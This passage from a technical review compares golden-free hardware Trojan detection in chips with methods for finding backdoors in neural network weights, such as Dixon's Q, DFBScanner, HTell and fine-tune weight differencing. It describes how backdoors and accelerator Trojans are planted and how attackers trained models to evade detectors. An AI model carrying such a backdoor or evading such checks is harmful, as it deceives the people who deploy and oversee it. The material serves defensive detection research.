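Clustering can also compare measurements of a single chip taken at different times. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, simulated 200 clean chips and 200 with a Trojan that draws almost no power while dormant. The two sets overlapped completely, even after principal component analysis. A chip with an active Trojan could use less power than another chip whose Trojan was dormant. But in any one chip, the power changed noticeably when the Trojan switched on, because process variation was the same before and after.

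*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* relies on such a change, looking for two groups among many electromagnetic recordings of one device. A wavelet transform first turns each recording into an image of the energy the chip emitted at each frequency and moment. A brief burst from a Trojan appears as a local change in this image. An image-recognition network then reduces the image to 512 numbers describing its shapes and textures. Principal component analysis condenses these to 64–87 numbers for the tampered circuits, and a weighted sum combines those into one.

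The program then fits the results with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of one or more bell curves. More curves always fit better, so it uses a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra curve. Two curves must beat one by at least 10 points. Two curves scored 19 points worse than one for the clean encryption circuit, and between 135 and 3,251 points better for the four tampered versions. Two of these Trojans leaked the key and two switched off the encryption.

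The method also requires at least 20% of recordings to look abnormal before it flags a chip, so it can miss a Trojan that is active too often as well. If a Trojan were active in 90% of recordings, the method would treat those recordings as normal because they form the larger group. Only the clean 10% would count as abnormal, so the chip would pass. A Trojan is easiest to detect when it is active about half the time, like the first one in the test, which switched on midway through 1,000 encryptions and stayed on.

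The chip must also do much the same work in every recording. An encryption circuit does, but a processor that alternates between two kinds of task could produce two groups of recordings even without a Trojan. Testing one clean circuit on one board gives little idea of how often that would happen.

For Trojans that are always active, Tahghigh and Salmani divide each recording into short windows and measure the strength of each frequency. Over many repetitions of the same work, they calculate each frequency's stability, which is its average strength divided by its variance. A frequency that is equally strong every time scores high. They then count the curves that a Gaussian mixture needs to fit these stability values. This count should change with window length in a clean circuit but not in a tampered one.

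The size of the count is a poor guide because their two papers report opposite results. The later one, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, puts more weight on how much the count varies between repetitions and how often it reaches the researchers' limit of ten than on its size. With the key-leaking Trojan, the count was nearly always ten and hardly varied.

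But a count stuck at the maximum can't vary, so some of that steadiness may come from the limit rather than the Trojan. The researchers repeated the analysis with limits of 8 and 12, and the count again stayed near the maximum. The result is therefore not specific to a limit of ten, but these tests don't show how the count would behave without a limit. The evidence so far covers two always-active Trojans in one encryption circuit, and Tahghigh and Salmani acknowledge that the results may depend on probe position and noise.

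### When every chip has the same Trojan

A foundry that alters the layout before making a batch will normally put the Trojan into every chip. Clustering then finds only one group, because 100 chips with the same Trojan are as alike as 100 clean ones. The ring-oscillator method of Ghimire and colleagues cannot detect the Trojan in this case. The method of Nguyen and colleagues can, but only because the buyer still dissects one chip from the group. Clustering helps only when the Trojan is in part of the batch, because the buyer can then use the groups to choose which chips to dissect.

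The two simulation methods also work when every chip is tampered with, because their standard comes from the design. LASCA, however, can miss a Trojan that is in only some of the chips. Both simulation methods, like any comparison with a design, miss a Trojan that was already in the design.

Comparing one chip with itself over time doesn't depend on how many other chips have the Trojan, but the Trojan must change its behaviour during the test. Hoque and colleagues' method requires the Trojan's memory to differ between two runs, and the wavelet method requires the Trojan to be active in some recordings and inactive in others. Neither will find a Trojan that stays inactive throughout the test. The window-length method is meant for a Trojan that is always active.

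The hardest case is therefore a Trojan that is in every chip and stays dormant during all the tests. Clustering and comparison over time both miss it. A simulated reference could still find it if the dormant circuit affects the measurements, as LASCA's payload gates do. Self-referencing, HTOutlier or dissection could also find it.

| Method | What replaces the golden chip | What the tester must still trust | Tested on |
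|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted region (Liu, Huang and Makris) | Simulated clean chips, adjusted to the wafer | The design, the simulation and the foundry's monitors | Real chips |
| LASCA (Vakil and colleagues) | Predicted delays, corrected by a neural network | The design and timing software, and that most chips are alike | Simulation |
| Backscattering (Nguyen and colleagues) | Other chips, and one dissected chip per group | The dissection and the design used to check it | 100 real FPGA boards |
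| Ring oscillators (Ghimire and colleagues) | Readings from other chips | The built-in sensors, and some way to identify the clean cluster | 32 real chips |
| Two runs compared (Hoque and colleagues) | The same chip at another time | The design, and that the Trojan's memory changes | Simulation and three real FPGAs |
| Wavelet images (Tahghigh and Salmani) | Other recordings of the same chip | That the Trojan is active in roughly 20% to 80% of recordings | Real FPGA |
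| Window lengths (Tahghigh and Salmani) | The same recordings, analysed at other window lengths | That a clean circuit's count would vary | Real FPGA |

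## What in an AI model corresponds to the chip, its emissions and its clean copy?

The comparison between tampered chips and tampered neural networks goes back to 2017, when Liu and colleagues called the backdoors they had built "neural Trojans", after hardware Trojans. Both kinds of Trojan act maliciously only under a rare condition, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose them.

The differences they named were that the buyer has no golden "chip" and that even a clean network makes mistakes. Because of those mistakes, a tester can't reject a network for one wrong answer, as they could a chip. An adder that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is either broken or tampered with. Liu and colleagues' network misclassified about 2% of legitimate inputs, which would be about 200 errors in a test of 10,000 images. If the trigger happened to be among those images, it would add only one more error.

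None of the three defences Liu and colleagues tested examines the weights. The first looks for unusual inputs, and caught 99.8% of triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs. The second trains the network further on clean data, which cut the trigger's success rate to below 6% but lowered ordinary accuracy by two percentage points. The third passes each input through another network that has learned to reproduce only legitimate data, but 9.8% of triggers still worked. Judging whether chip-screening methods could work on the weights requires extending Liu and colleagues' comparison.

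### The design and its variation

A network's architecture is its closest equivalent to a chip's netlist. It consists of the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the connections between them. A buyer who knows the architecture would notice an extra layer. But the architecture determines only the number of weights, not their values, which nobody specifies.

Training produces those values. In Liu and colleagues' notation, each training step replaces the weights w with

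w − α∇E

where E is the network's error on the training examples, ∇E is how quickly the error rises as each weight increases, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The steps lead towards weights with a low error, but many different sets of weights can have one. Imagine a network that just multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and suppose the correct output is always six times the input. Weights of 2 and 3 give no error, but neither do 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. The pair that training arrives at depends on where it starts, and training programs normally start from random values. They also tend to shuffle the examples, which adds more randomness.

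This randomness is the nearest counterpart to process variation, but it is much harder to correct for. Process variation usually moves a transistor a limited distance from a value the designer chose. Du and colleagues could cancel a chip-wide shift because the design fixes how two regions' currents compare. No design fixes the ratio of a to b in the example above, which is 2/3 in one clean network and 1/6 in another. Foundries also have statistical models of their process variation, while finding out how clean weights vary requires training or collecting many clean networks.

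Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, note that when an attacker retrains all of a small network to add a backdoor, few of its weights stay the same. Honest retraining from a new random start would presumably change most of the weights too, so a large difference from an earlier version does not by itself indicate tampering.

### Reordering the hidden neurons

Even two networks that compute exactly the same thing can have different weights in every position. Liu and colleagues give a small example network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and output layers) and one output:

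h<sub>1</sub> = φ(w<sub>11</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>21</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = φ(w<sub>12</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>22</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)

o = φ(w<sub>o1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>o2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>)

Here φ is the fixed function that each neuron applies to its sum. Now swap the two hidden neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights together. With some invented weights, the stored values change like this:

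| Version | Into first hidden neuron | Into second hidden neuron | Into output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2 | −1, 4 | 3, 0.5 |
| Swapped | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 3 |

With inputs of 2 and 1, and φ left out to keep the arithmetic short, the original's hidden neurons give 4 and 2, so the output is 3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 13. In the swapped version, they give 2 and 4, and the output is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 13. The two versions store different numbers in all six positions, but their outputs match for every input, with or without φ, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.

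The neurons in a hidden layer of 100 can be put in about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup> different orders, and every other hidden layer can be reordered too. The subtractor is in the same place on every copy of a chip, so a tester can compare it across chips. But the 500th weight of one network has no particular connection to the 500th weight of another trained separately, so detectors that compare networks need features that don't depend on the order. HTOutlier's assumption that nearby gates vary together has no obvious counterpart either, since two hidden neurons next to each other in the file may have nothing else in common.

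Position does matter at a network's inputs and outputs. In an image classifier, each input corresponds to a particular pixel and each output neuron to a particular class. A network that recognises handwritten digits has ten output neurons in a known order, each with its own weights, and all ten do a similar job. These neurons are probably the closest thing in a network to the comparable regions of a chip.

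### Exact values, but no emissions

Someone inspecting a network has a large advantage over a chip tester, who has to infer what is inside the chip from noisy measurements. A program can read every weight exactly in a single pass. A copy of a weight file is also identical to the original, whereas two clean chips never match perfectly. A buyer with a trusted copy, or just its checksum, can therefore find out at once whether anything has changed. Golden-free methods are for buyers who have neither, for example because the seller put the backdoor in during training.

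Those buyers can read every weight exactly, but nothing in the model file shows which of several million weights, if any, is wrong. They are like an inspector with a perfect photograph of every transistor on a chip but no layout file to compare it with.

A stored file also has no emissions of its own. The memory chip that holds it draws some current, but measuring that current would only reveal bits that software can already read. Side-channel detection collects physical readings from a working circuit, then uses statistics to decide whether they are unusual. Only the statistical step can be tried on a stored file, with weights in place of readings.

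### Measuring a network while it runs

A network can be measured physically while it runs, because a chip does the arithmetic and the chip's current depends on the numbers involved. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) put a $3 magnetic sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor. From the sensor's signal, they could work out the type and arrangement of the layers in the network the processor was running.

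Most published detectors that use such signals look for adversarial inputs rather than tampered weights. An attacker alters these inputs slightly to mislead a network that may itself be intact. *EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) detects them from electromagnetic emissions. *AdvHunter* (2024) uses hardware performance counters, processor registers that count events such as failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* uses similar indicators from a graphics processor.

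In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) detected adversarial inputs by measuring the power that two microcontrollers (small, cheap processors) used while running small networks. They tested 318,400 inputs, missing 40 adversarial ones and raising no false alarms. For each output class, they compared the measurements with recordings of the power used when the same network processed harmless inputs on the same device. They point out that a change to the network or a hardware fault could also set off an alarm, and that the method can't tell these causes apart. They did not test it on altered networks.

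Few tests have dealt with altered or backdoored networks. One measured power on a microcontroller, another measured power on an FPGA, and a third used counters inside an accelerator, a chip specialised for running networks.

**Power on a microcontroller.** *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak's earlier method, is for people who have licensed a network but can't read its weights. While the network is clean, the user runs it 500 times on one fixed input and records the device's power. A filter keeps only the frequency where the device's own activity shows up, 225 kHz in this case. One recording becomes the golden template, and the other 499 show how closely clean recordings normally match it. To check the network later, the user runs the same input a few more times, and a statistical test compares how well the new recordings match the template with how well the clean ones did.

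The researchers altered four small networks in three ways: retraining the whole network to add a backdoor, retraining only the last layer on mislabelled data, and flipping bits in four of the last layer's weights. They made 100 versions of each network for each type of change. With five new recordings per check, the method detected all 1,200 altered versions and raised no false alarms in 400 clean trials. It also detected all 100 versions of a digit-recognition network with a single bit changed in an early layer. Changes grew as they passed through the later layers, so measuring only the last layer was enough.

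With three recordings, the results were very different. The table shows how many cases out of 100 the method judged correctly.

| Network's task | Backdoor | Retrained last layer | Bit flips | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 23 |
| Detecting a person in view | 61 | 52 | 27 | 52 |
| Classifying small photographs | 84 | 77 | 15 | 46 |
| Recognising digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 74 |

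For all four networks, the method flagged clean versions more often than bit-flipped ones. For spoken keywords, it flagged 77 clean cases and only 16 bit-flipped ones. Noise alone would not explain this reversal, since it should make the two rates more alike. The test's threshold was also supposed to allow at most about one false alarm in 100,000. The method's perfect scores with five recordings may well be right, but the probabilities it gives for its verdicts look unreliable. Even with no false alarms in 400 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

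*Michscan* also depends on a golden reference. The user must record the template on every device and be sure that the network is clean at the time. Paul and Zuzak criticise earlier methods for trusting the network's owner, but they assume that the network is clean when the owner delivers it. If the seller had already put in a backdoor, the template would include it. The method can therefore detect tampering that happens after delivery, but not the kind Liu and colleagues describe.

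The detector in *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) doesn't need a clean copy of the suspect network. The researchers put Nvidia's open-source accelerator design on an FPGA and added a small sensor circuit beside it. The sensor measures how far a clock signal travels along a chain of gates in a fixed time. When the accelerator draws more power, the supply voltage dips, the gates slow down and the signal travels less far.

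The baseline was a set of labelled recordings from 400 small, randomly designed networks for recognising digits. Each recording showed normal use, an attack with adversarial inputs, a backdoor attack, or an attempt to copy the network by querying it. The researchers trained a second network to identify which of these a single recording showed. It correctly classified 94.1% of the backdoor attacks and 97.4% of the normal runs. It also caught 83.1% of backdoor attacks that used a kind of trigger absent from its training data.

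These figures are lower than *Michscan*'s, but the task was harder because the detector had no reference for the particular network. However, Yan and colleagues divided the recordings into training and test sets, but apparently not the networks, so the detector may have been trained on other recordings of the network it was tested on. Overall accuracy also fell from 94% to between 41% and 48% when they moved the sensor to other parts of the chip. Adding some recordings from the new positions to the training data raised it to between 70% and 91%.

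The detector checks each run separately, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 2.6%, a camera system that classified one image a second would produce about 94 an hour. The detector is also designed to detect an attack in progress, not to screen a network before use. Yan, Qiu and Zhang added a second set of images in a later version, *UniGuard*, and acknowledged there that the detector could miss some new kinds of attack.

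**Counters in the accelerator.** *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building counters into the accelerator to summarise each layer's outputs, for example by their average, spread and the share that are close to zero. A small detector on the same chip compares these figures with those stored from the clean network. It is designed to detect bit flips, not backdoors. The detection rate was up to 98% for image networks and between 74% and 95% for language models. Against attackers who knew which statistics the counters recorded and tried to keep them normal, the detector was at least 93.8% accurate.

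Rahaman and colleagues obtained these figures by imitating the counters in software on a graphics processor. They used a larger detector than the one they designed for the chip, so the accuracy of the actual hardware is unknown. Their method also needs a clean network at the start, to produce the numbers the chip stores and to train the detector on clean and attacked runs. The chip stores only a few numbers per layer, so it doesn't need a full copy of the network.

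### When the accelerator itself has a Trojan

Any inspection of weights relies on the chip using the weights in the file. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that a tampered chip can make a clean network misbehave. In their attack, a manufacturer who knows the network that a chip will run alters the circuits that compute some of its neurons. On a chosen input, those neurons give slightly wrong results, and the errors carry through the later layers and change the answer. In simulated seven-layer networks for recognising digits, affecting an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer was enough. The weights and the answers on the test data stayed the same.

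Companies usually make accelerators without knowing which networks they will run. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a Trojan that an attacker can load with a backdoor after the chip is in use. An accelerator can't hold a whole network at once, so the weights pass through it in portions. The Trojan acts only when the targeted network runs. It then replaces a few of that network's weights inside the chip, and the accelerator calculates with the altered values.

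Warnecke and colleagues tested this on a commercial accelerator design running a network that recognises traffic signs. The Trojan replaced 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total. The network classified a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if the image contained a trigger pattern covering 6.25% of its area. It classified signs without the trigger as usual, and ran no more slowly.

The file in the car's memory remains clean, so its checksum is correct and a weight-by-weight comparison with a golden copy would find no difference. A buyer who tested the file on another computer wouldn't see the backdoor either, because it exists only in the tampered accelerator.

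Finding it is therefore a chip-inspection problem again, and Liu and colleagues had suggested that existing methods for hardware Trojans could handle such cases. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger, slightly more than the 0.2% at which HTOutlier caught nearly all Trojans in simulation, but HTOutlier needs a clean netlist. Warnecke and colleagues assume that the accelerator's designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan, so the netlist would contain it too and no golden version would exist. They see reverse engineering the circuit as the only practical option, though a difficult one. If the foundry added the Trojan instead, the designer would still have a clean netlist, but a carmaker who bought the accelerator probably wouldn't.

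Monitors inside the accelerator may not help either. Rahaman and colleagues accept that a Trojan added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the same chip, including theirs. An external power measurement like *Michscan*'s is harder to bypass this way, and it depends on the weights the chip actually uses. *Michscan* might detect the replacement if the user had recorded the template before the attacker loaded the backdoor, but Paul and Zuzak did not test it on a tampered accelerator.

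## Can parts of one network reveal a backdoor in its weights?

A classifier's output neurons all do a similar job, so a tester can try using them as references for each other. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for one class whose weights stand out from the rest. Their method is the closest published counterpart to comparing regions of one chip. The test is static and needs neither input data nor a clean network, but newer detectors have since outperformed it.

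### Why the target class should stand out

The last layer of a classifier takes in the outputs of the layer before it, known as features, and has one row of weights for each class. Each class's score is the sum of the features, weighted by that class's row. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Every training example changes every row. For class i, the change is

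change in W<sub>i</sub> = η(y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)z

where z is the list of features, p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the network gave to class i, y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the network gives an image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. Leaving out η, the cat row gains 0.3 times the features, the dog row loses 0.2 times the features, and the horse row loses 0.1 times.

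In the networks that Fields and colleagues consider, the features can't be negative because the previous layer replaces any negative output with zero. Adding features to a row therefore raises its average weight, and subtracting them lowers it.

In a clean network, each row gains only from images of its own class. A typical attacker adds the trigger to images from every class and labels them all as the target class. An image of a dog with a small patch in the corner still has most of a dog's features, so the target row gains from the features of every class, and its average should be higher than the others. Because the gains and losses from each example cancel out across the rows, the other averages should also fall slightly.

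Reordering the hidden neurons only changes the order of the weights in a row, so the row's average stays the same. The argument requires a trigger that works on images of every class. According to NIST's *image classification aug2020*, the model set that Fields and colleagues drew on also includes triggers that attack only one or two classes. With those, the target row would gain from far fewer images.

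### Measuring the gap

Fields and colleagues average each row and apply Dixon's Q, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose a network has eight classes. The smallest row average is −0.008, the second-largest is 0.012 and the largest is 0.030. Dividing the gap between the two largest averages (0.018) by the full range (0.038) gives Q = 0.47. This is just above 0.468, the standard threshold for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the network, and the class with the average of 0.030 is the likely target. The other five averages don't affect the result.

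The 90% threshold allows for an outlier at either end of the range, but only a high outlier matters here. If the averages of clean rows follow a bell curve, about one clean network in 20 would therefore exceed the threshold by chance.

Adding the same amount to every average, or multiplying them all by the same factor, leaves Q unchanged. The test is therefore unaffected by differences that change all classes equally, much as HTOutlier is unaffected by a shift in a whole chip's current. But since no design specifies how the rows should compare, the test depends on the assumption that a clean network's rows have similar averages.

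### Results on image classifiers

The main test used 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. Some of the triggers were solid-coloured polygons pasted onto the image, and others were Instagram-style filters that changed the whole image. Between 2% and 50% of the training data was poisoned.

For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, or about 19 of the 502. For filter triggers, the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, a threshold of 0.3 missed only 2% of backdoored models while flagging 9% of clean ones. The paper's table gives 16.3% missed at the same false positive rate. These are the figures from the table:

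| Trigger | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The table is probably right. In it, reducing the share of missed filter models to 4.7% meant flagging nearly half the clean ones, so the method could not have missed only 2% while flagging 9% of clean models. Fields and colleagues' poster on the work also gives a detection rate of 85% for filters at a 9% false positive rate, close to the table's figure. The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 98% with under 4% false positives, which matches only the polygon results.

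The researchers also chose these thresholds using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A buyer with a single network could use the standard threshold for Dixon's Q instead, but the error rates above don't show how well that would work.

The test did better on networks that recognise German traffic signs, separating 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones without error. These networks also helped rule out extra training examples as the reason the target class stands out. Poisoning usually adds examples to that class, which might raise its average even without a trigger. Some traffic signs had about ten times as many examples as others, yet the clean networks showed no clear outliers. In the backdoored networks, the target row stood out whether the attacker chose a sign with 210 examples or one with 2,250.

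Fields and colleagues then tried the test on a subtler attack, TrojanNN, which starts with a trained network, designs a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons, and retrains only some of the layers. The target row still stood out in face and speech recognition networks, but the test missed a backdoored age classifier. The attack had raised the target row's average and lowered the others, as expected, but the target's average was unusually low in the clean network, so the increase didn't make it the largest.

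The researchers could see that increase only because they had the clean network for comparison. Dixon's Q depends on a row's final average, not on how far it has moved, so the test can miss a backdoor if the target class's row starts with a low average. For the same reason, it can falsely flag a clean network that has one naturally high row.

### Code models with two classes

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same signature in language models that classify computer code. The two tasks were to decide whether a program was vulnerable to attack and whether two pieces of code were clones. The trigger was either a line of code that had no effect or a renamed variable.

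Both tasks have only two classes, so Dixon's Q can't be used. With two averages, the second-largest is also the smallest, so the gap between the top two equals the range and Q is always 1. Averages of 0.010 and 0.011 give the same Q as averages of 0.010 and 0.500. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of weights in each row and checked whether the target's distribution was shifted to the right.

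They found no such shift in 27 backdoored versions of nine models. Most of the backdoors worked well. In clone detection, for example, the trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time.

For four of the models, the researchers repeated the training with every layer frozen except the classifier layer, so any trace of the backdoor had to be in that layer. They still saw no major shift, even though the renamed-variable trigger worked 61% to 74% of the time. The other trigger worked no more than 25% of the time in these models, so its results are weak evidence.

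Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor's effect may have been spread over more weights, because their models were much larger than the image classifiers. Reese and colleagues likewise say that a network's depth and capacity affect how visible a backdoor is in its weights. But model size doesn't explain the result for the frozen models, where only one layer could change. Hussain and colleagues' other explanation, which could apply to the frozen models too, is that the code triggers were subtler than image filters, so the models needed only very small changes to learn them.

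The training rule suggests another possible reason. With two classes, every example adds to one row exactly what it subtracts from the other, so the two rows move in opposite directions even in a clean network, and there is no third row to show how large a gap is normal. Fields and colleagues' argument also requires features that are never negative, but in many language models they can be.

### Looking beyond the average

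A row can respond more strongly to a trigger without a change in its average weight. Suppose a trigger raises the last of three features by 2. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the class's score rises by 0.2. With weights of 0, 0 and 0.3, it rises by 0.6, but the average weight is still 0.1.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of variety in practice. Some attacks raised the target row's average, as Fields and colleagues had predicted. In one network, the attack mainly raised the target's bias, a constant that the last layer adds to each class's score. In others, the attack changed the shape of the weight distribution. Some target rows had more large negative weights, which lowered the average.

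Their detector, DFBScanner, is also static and reads only the last layer, but it calculates up to 62 indicators for each class. These include the average, spread and overall size of the class's weights, its bias, and how much its row of weights differs in direction from the other rows. Many of the indicators measure how far a class is from the average of all classes, so they still compare parts of one network. DFBScanner combines the indicators into one score per class and flags the network if the pattern of scores differs too much from the average pattern from clean models. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

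On a test set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two clean ones (0.95%). On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16 clean ones (4.19%). The larger set gives a better estimate of the false positive rate. Each check took about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

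However, the researchers first used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators, the clean pattern and the thresholds. In the most accurate version, they chose these separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. DFBScanner needs no images and no clean copy of the suspect network, but it depends on other models much more than Dixon's Q does.

### Running only the last part

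*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, another detector from the same group. Unlike a static detector, HTell runs the network, but only its head, the final part that turns features into class scores. The head is a single layer in some networks and several in others.

HTell feeds random numbers to the head in place of features and averages the resulting probabilities for each class. The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the range of features that the network assigns to the target class, so the network will assign random features to that class unusually often. If one class's average is above a threshold, HTell flags the network and reports that class as the target.

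The random numbers should resemble the network's real features. The researchers find the features' range by passing a small batch of random images through the rest of the network. If the features are never negative, HTell usually draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, it draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

For a head with a single layer, this is closely related to Fields and colleagues' test. Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 average ½, so the average score for class i is

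(d/2) × (average weight of row i) + b<sub>i</sub>

where d is the number of features and b<sub>i</sub> is the bias. In the eight-class example, the top row's average was 0.018 above the next. With 512 features, as in the common ResNet18 network, and equal biases, this gives a lead of 256 × 0.018 = 4.6 in the average score. In terms of probabilities, a lead of that size makes the top class about 100 times as likely as the next. With numbers centred on zero, the average weight has no effect on the average score. HTell can then still detect a high bias, or a row with unusually large weights of either sign.

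The researchers compared HTell with Dixon's Q on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using various patch triggers. They tested 32 backdoored networks of each architecture.

| Architecture | Can features be negative? | Detected by Dixon's Q | Detected by HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | No | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | No | 97% | 97% |
| VGG16 | No | 3% | 100% |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 59% | 97% |
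| PreactResNet18 | Yes | 0% | 97% |

The results partly fit Fields and colleagues' derivation. Dixon's Q worked best on two architectures whose features are never negative and failed completely on one whose features can be. VGG16 is the exception. Its head has several layers, and Yu and colleagues suggest in the DFBScanner paper that this dilutes the signs of a backdoor in the last layer. HTell avoids the problem by running the whole head.

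Across a wider range of attacks, with 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, Dixon's Q detected only 57.78% of backdoored models and flagged 15.51% of clean ones, even though the researchers retuned its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. BARBIE, a 2025 method that runs the later layers and checks each class for signs of a backdoor, detected 87.85% but flagged 59.05% of clean models. On the full set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% and flagged nine clean models (2.11%).

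Backdoors were harder to detect when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data. In one test on three sizes of network, Dixon's Q detected 43 of 48 backdoored models when 10% of the data was poisoned, but only 32 when 1% was. HTell detected all 48 at 10% and 43 at 1%.

The two methods differed most when the attacker had tampered only with the early layers. In this test, the attacker supplied a backdoored feature extractor, and an honest user trained a new head on it. The user's data had no poisoned examples, so Fields and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect a high target row. Dixon's Q caught 3 of 120 such models, while HTell caught 119 and raised no false alarms on 60 clean ones.

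HTell has several limitations:

- It needs labelled models to set its threshold and choose the type of random numbers. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for this, and acknowledge that it could be difficult for a new architecture.
- It looks for a single target class. Some backdoors instead change each class to the next one, so no class stands out. The researchers caught 693 of 700 such models with a different version of HTell, but that version compares the network with the average of several clean ones.
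- Attackers who know how it works can often evade it. When the researchers trained backdoored models to do so, HTell's detection rate fell to between 5% and 54%, depending on the dataset and the type of evasion. DFBScanner's fell to between 2.5% and 65% in similar tests.

The second limitation applies to any comparison within one network. If the attack affects every class in a similar way, the classes are no longer useful references for each other. Clustering chips fails for much the same reason when the whole batch has the same Trojan.

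### Models that generate text

A text-generating model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its last layer scores every token in its vocabulary, so there is no short list of classes to compare. The small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) have vocabularies of about 50,000 to 150,000 tokens. Some tokens are far more common than others in ordinary text, so even a clean model's rows would probably differ widely. Dixon's Q is also meant for small samples with a single outlier.

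The hidden behaviour may not involve any particular token either. Khilar's backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the trigger phrase came first, they agreed with whatever the user suggested. The output changed with each question, so no single row of the last layer corresponded to a target class.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the language model as a classifier with a few single-token answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It then searches for words that make the model unusually confident in one answer. Ordinary words like "captivating" and "awful" also do this, so the method excludes words typical of each class. Excluding too many can also remove the trigger, which was "seriously" in one example. The method requires running the model and a set of clean labelled examples, and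 it doesn't apply to open-ended text.

*ConfGuard* (2025) uses the large number of possible outputs. It looks for text that the model generates with extremely high and steady confidence, which can be a sign that the model has memorised a hidden response. The method also requires running the model, and it detects a backdoor only when someone has used the trigger.

Khilar's own method is static for the suspect model, but it compares possible triggers instead of possible outputs. It is for models that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further from an existing base model. The tester subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what the fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, the tester then calculates

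‖ΔW x‖

where ΔW is the change in one of the early layers' weight matrices, x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the bars mean the overall size of the result. A large value means that the fine-tuning had a strong effect on how the layer responds to that token. The tester gets x by running the trusted base model, so the suspect never has to run.

Fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even without a backdoor, so comparing the tokens only with each other doesn't work. The token values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses at least five clean fine-tunes to calculate each token's normal average and spread, then ranks the suspect model's tokens by how far they are above normal.

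When the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In tests with new trigger phrases in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Since some token always ranks first, even in a clean model, Khilar also tested whether the scores could separate clean models from backdoored ones. One version of the test flagged none of six clean models and still detected every backdoor.

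These models had well under a billion parameters and had learned an artificial task. The method also needs golden references, namely the original base model and several clean fine-tunes of it.

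## Can a collection of other models stand in for the clean one?

DFBScanner, HTell and Khilar's method all use other models to decide what is normal. Some detectors depend entirely on a collection of other models. Given enough examples, a program can learn what clean weights usually look like, much as a tester with several golden chips can draw a trusted region around their measurements.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

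The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether someone who receives a trained model can tell if it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues completed the final report in January 2026.

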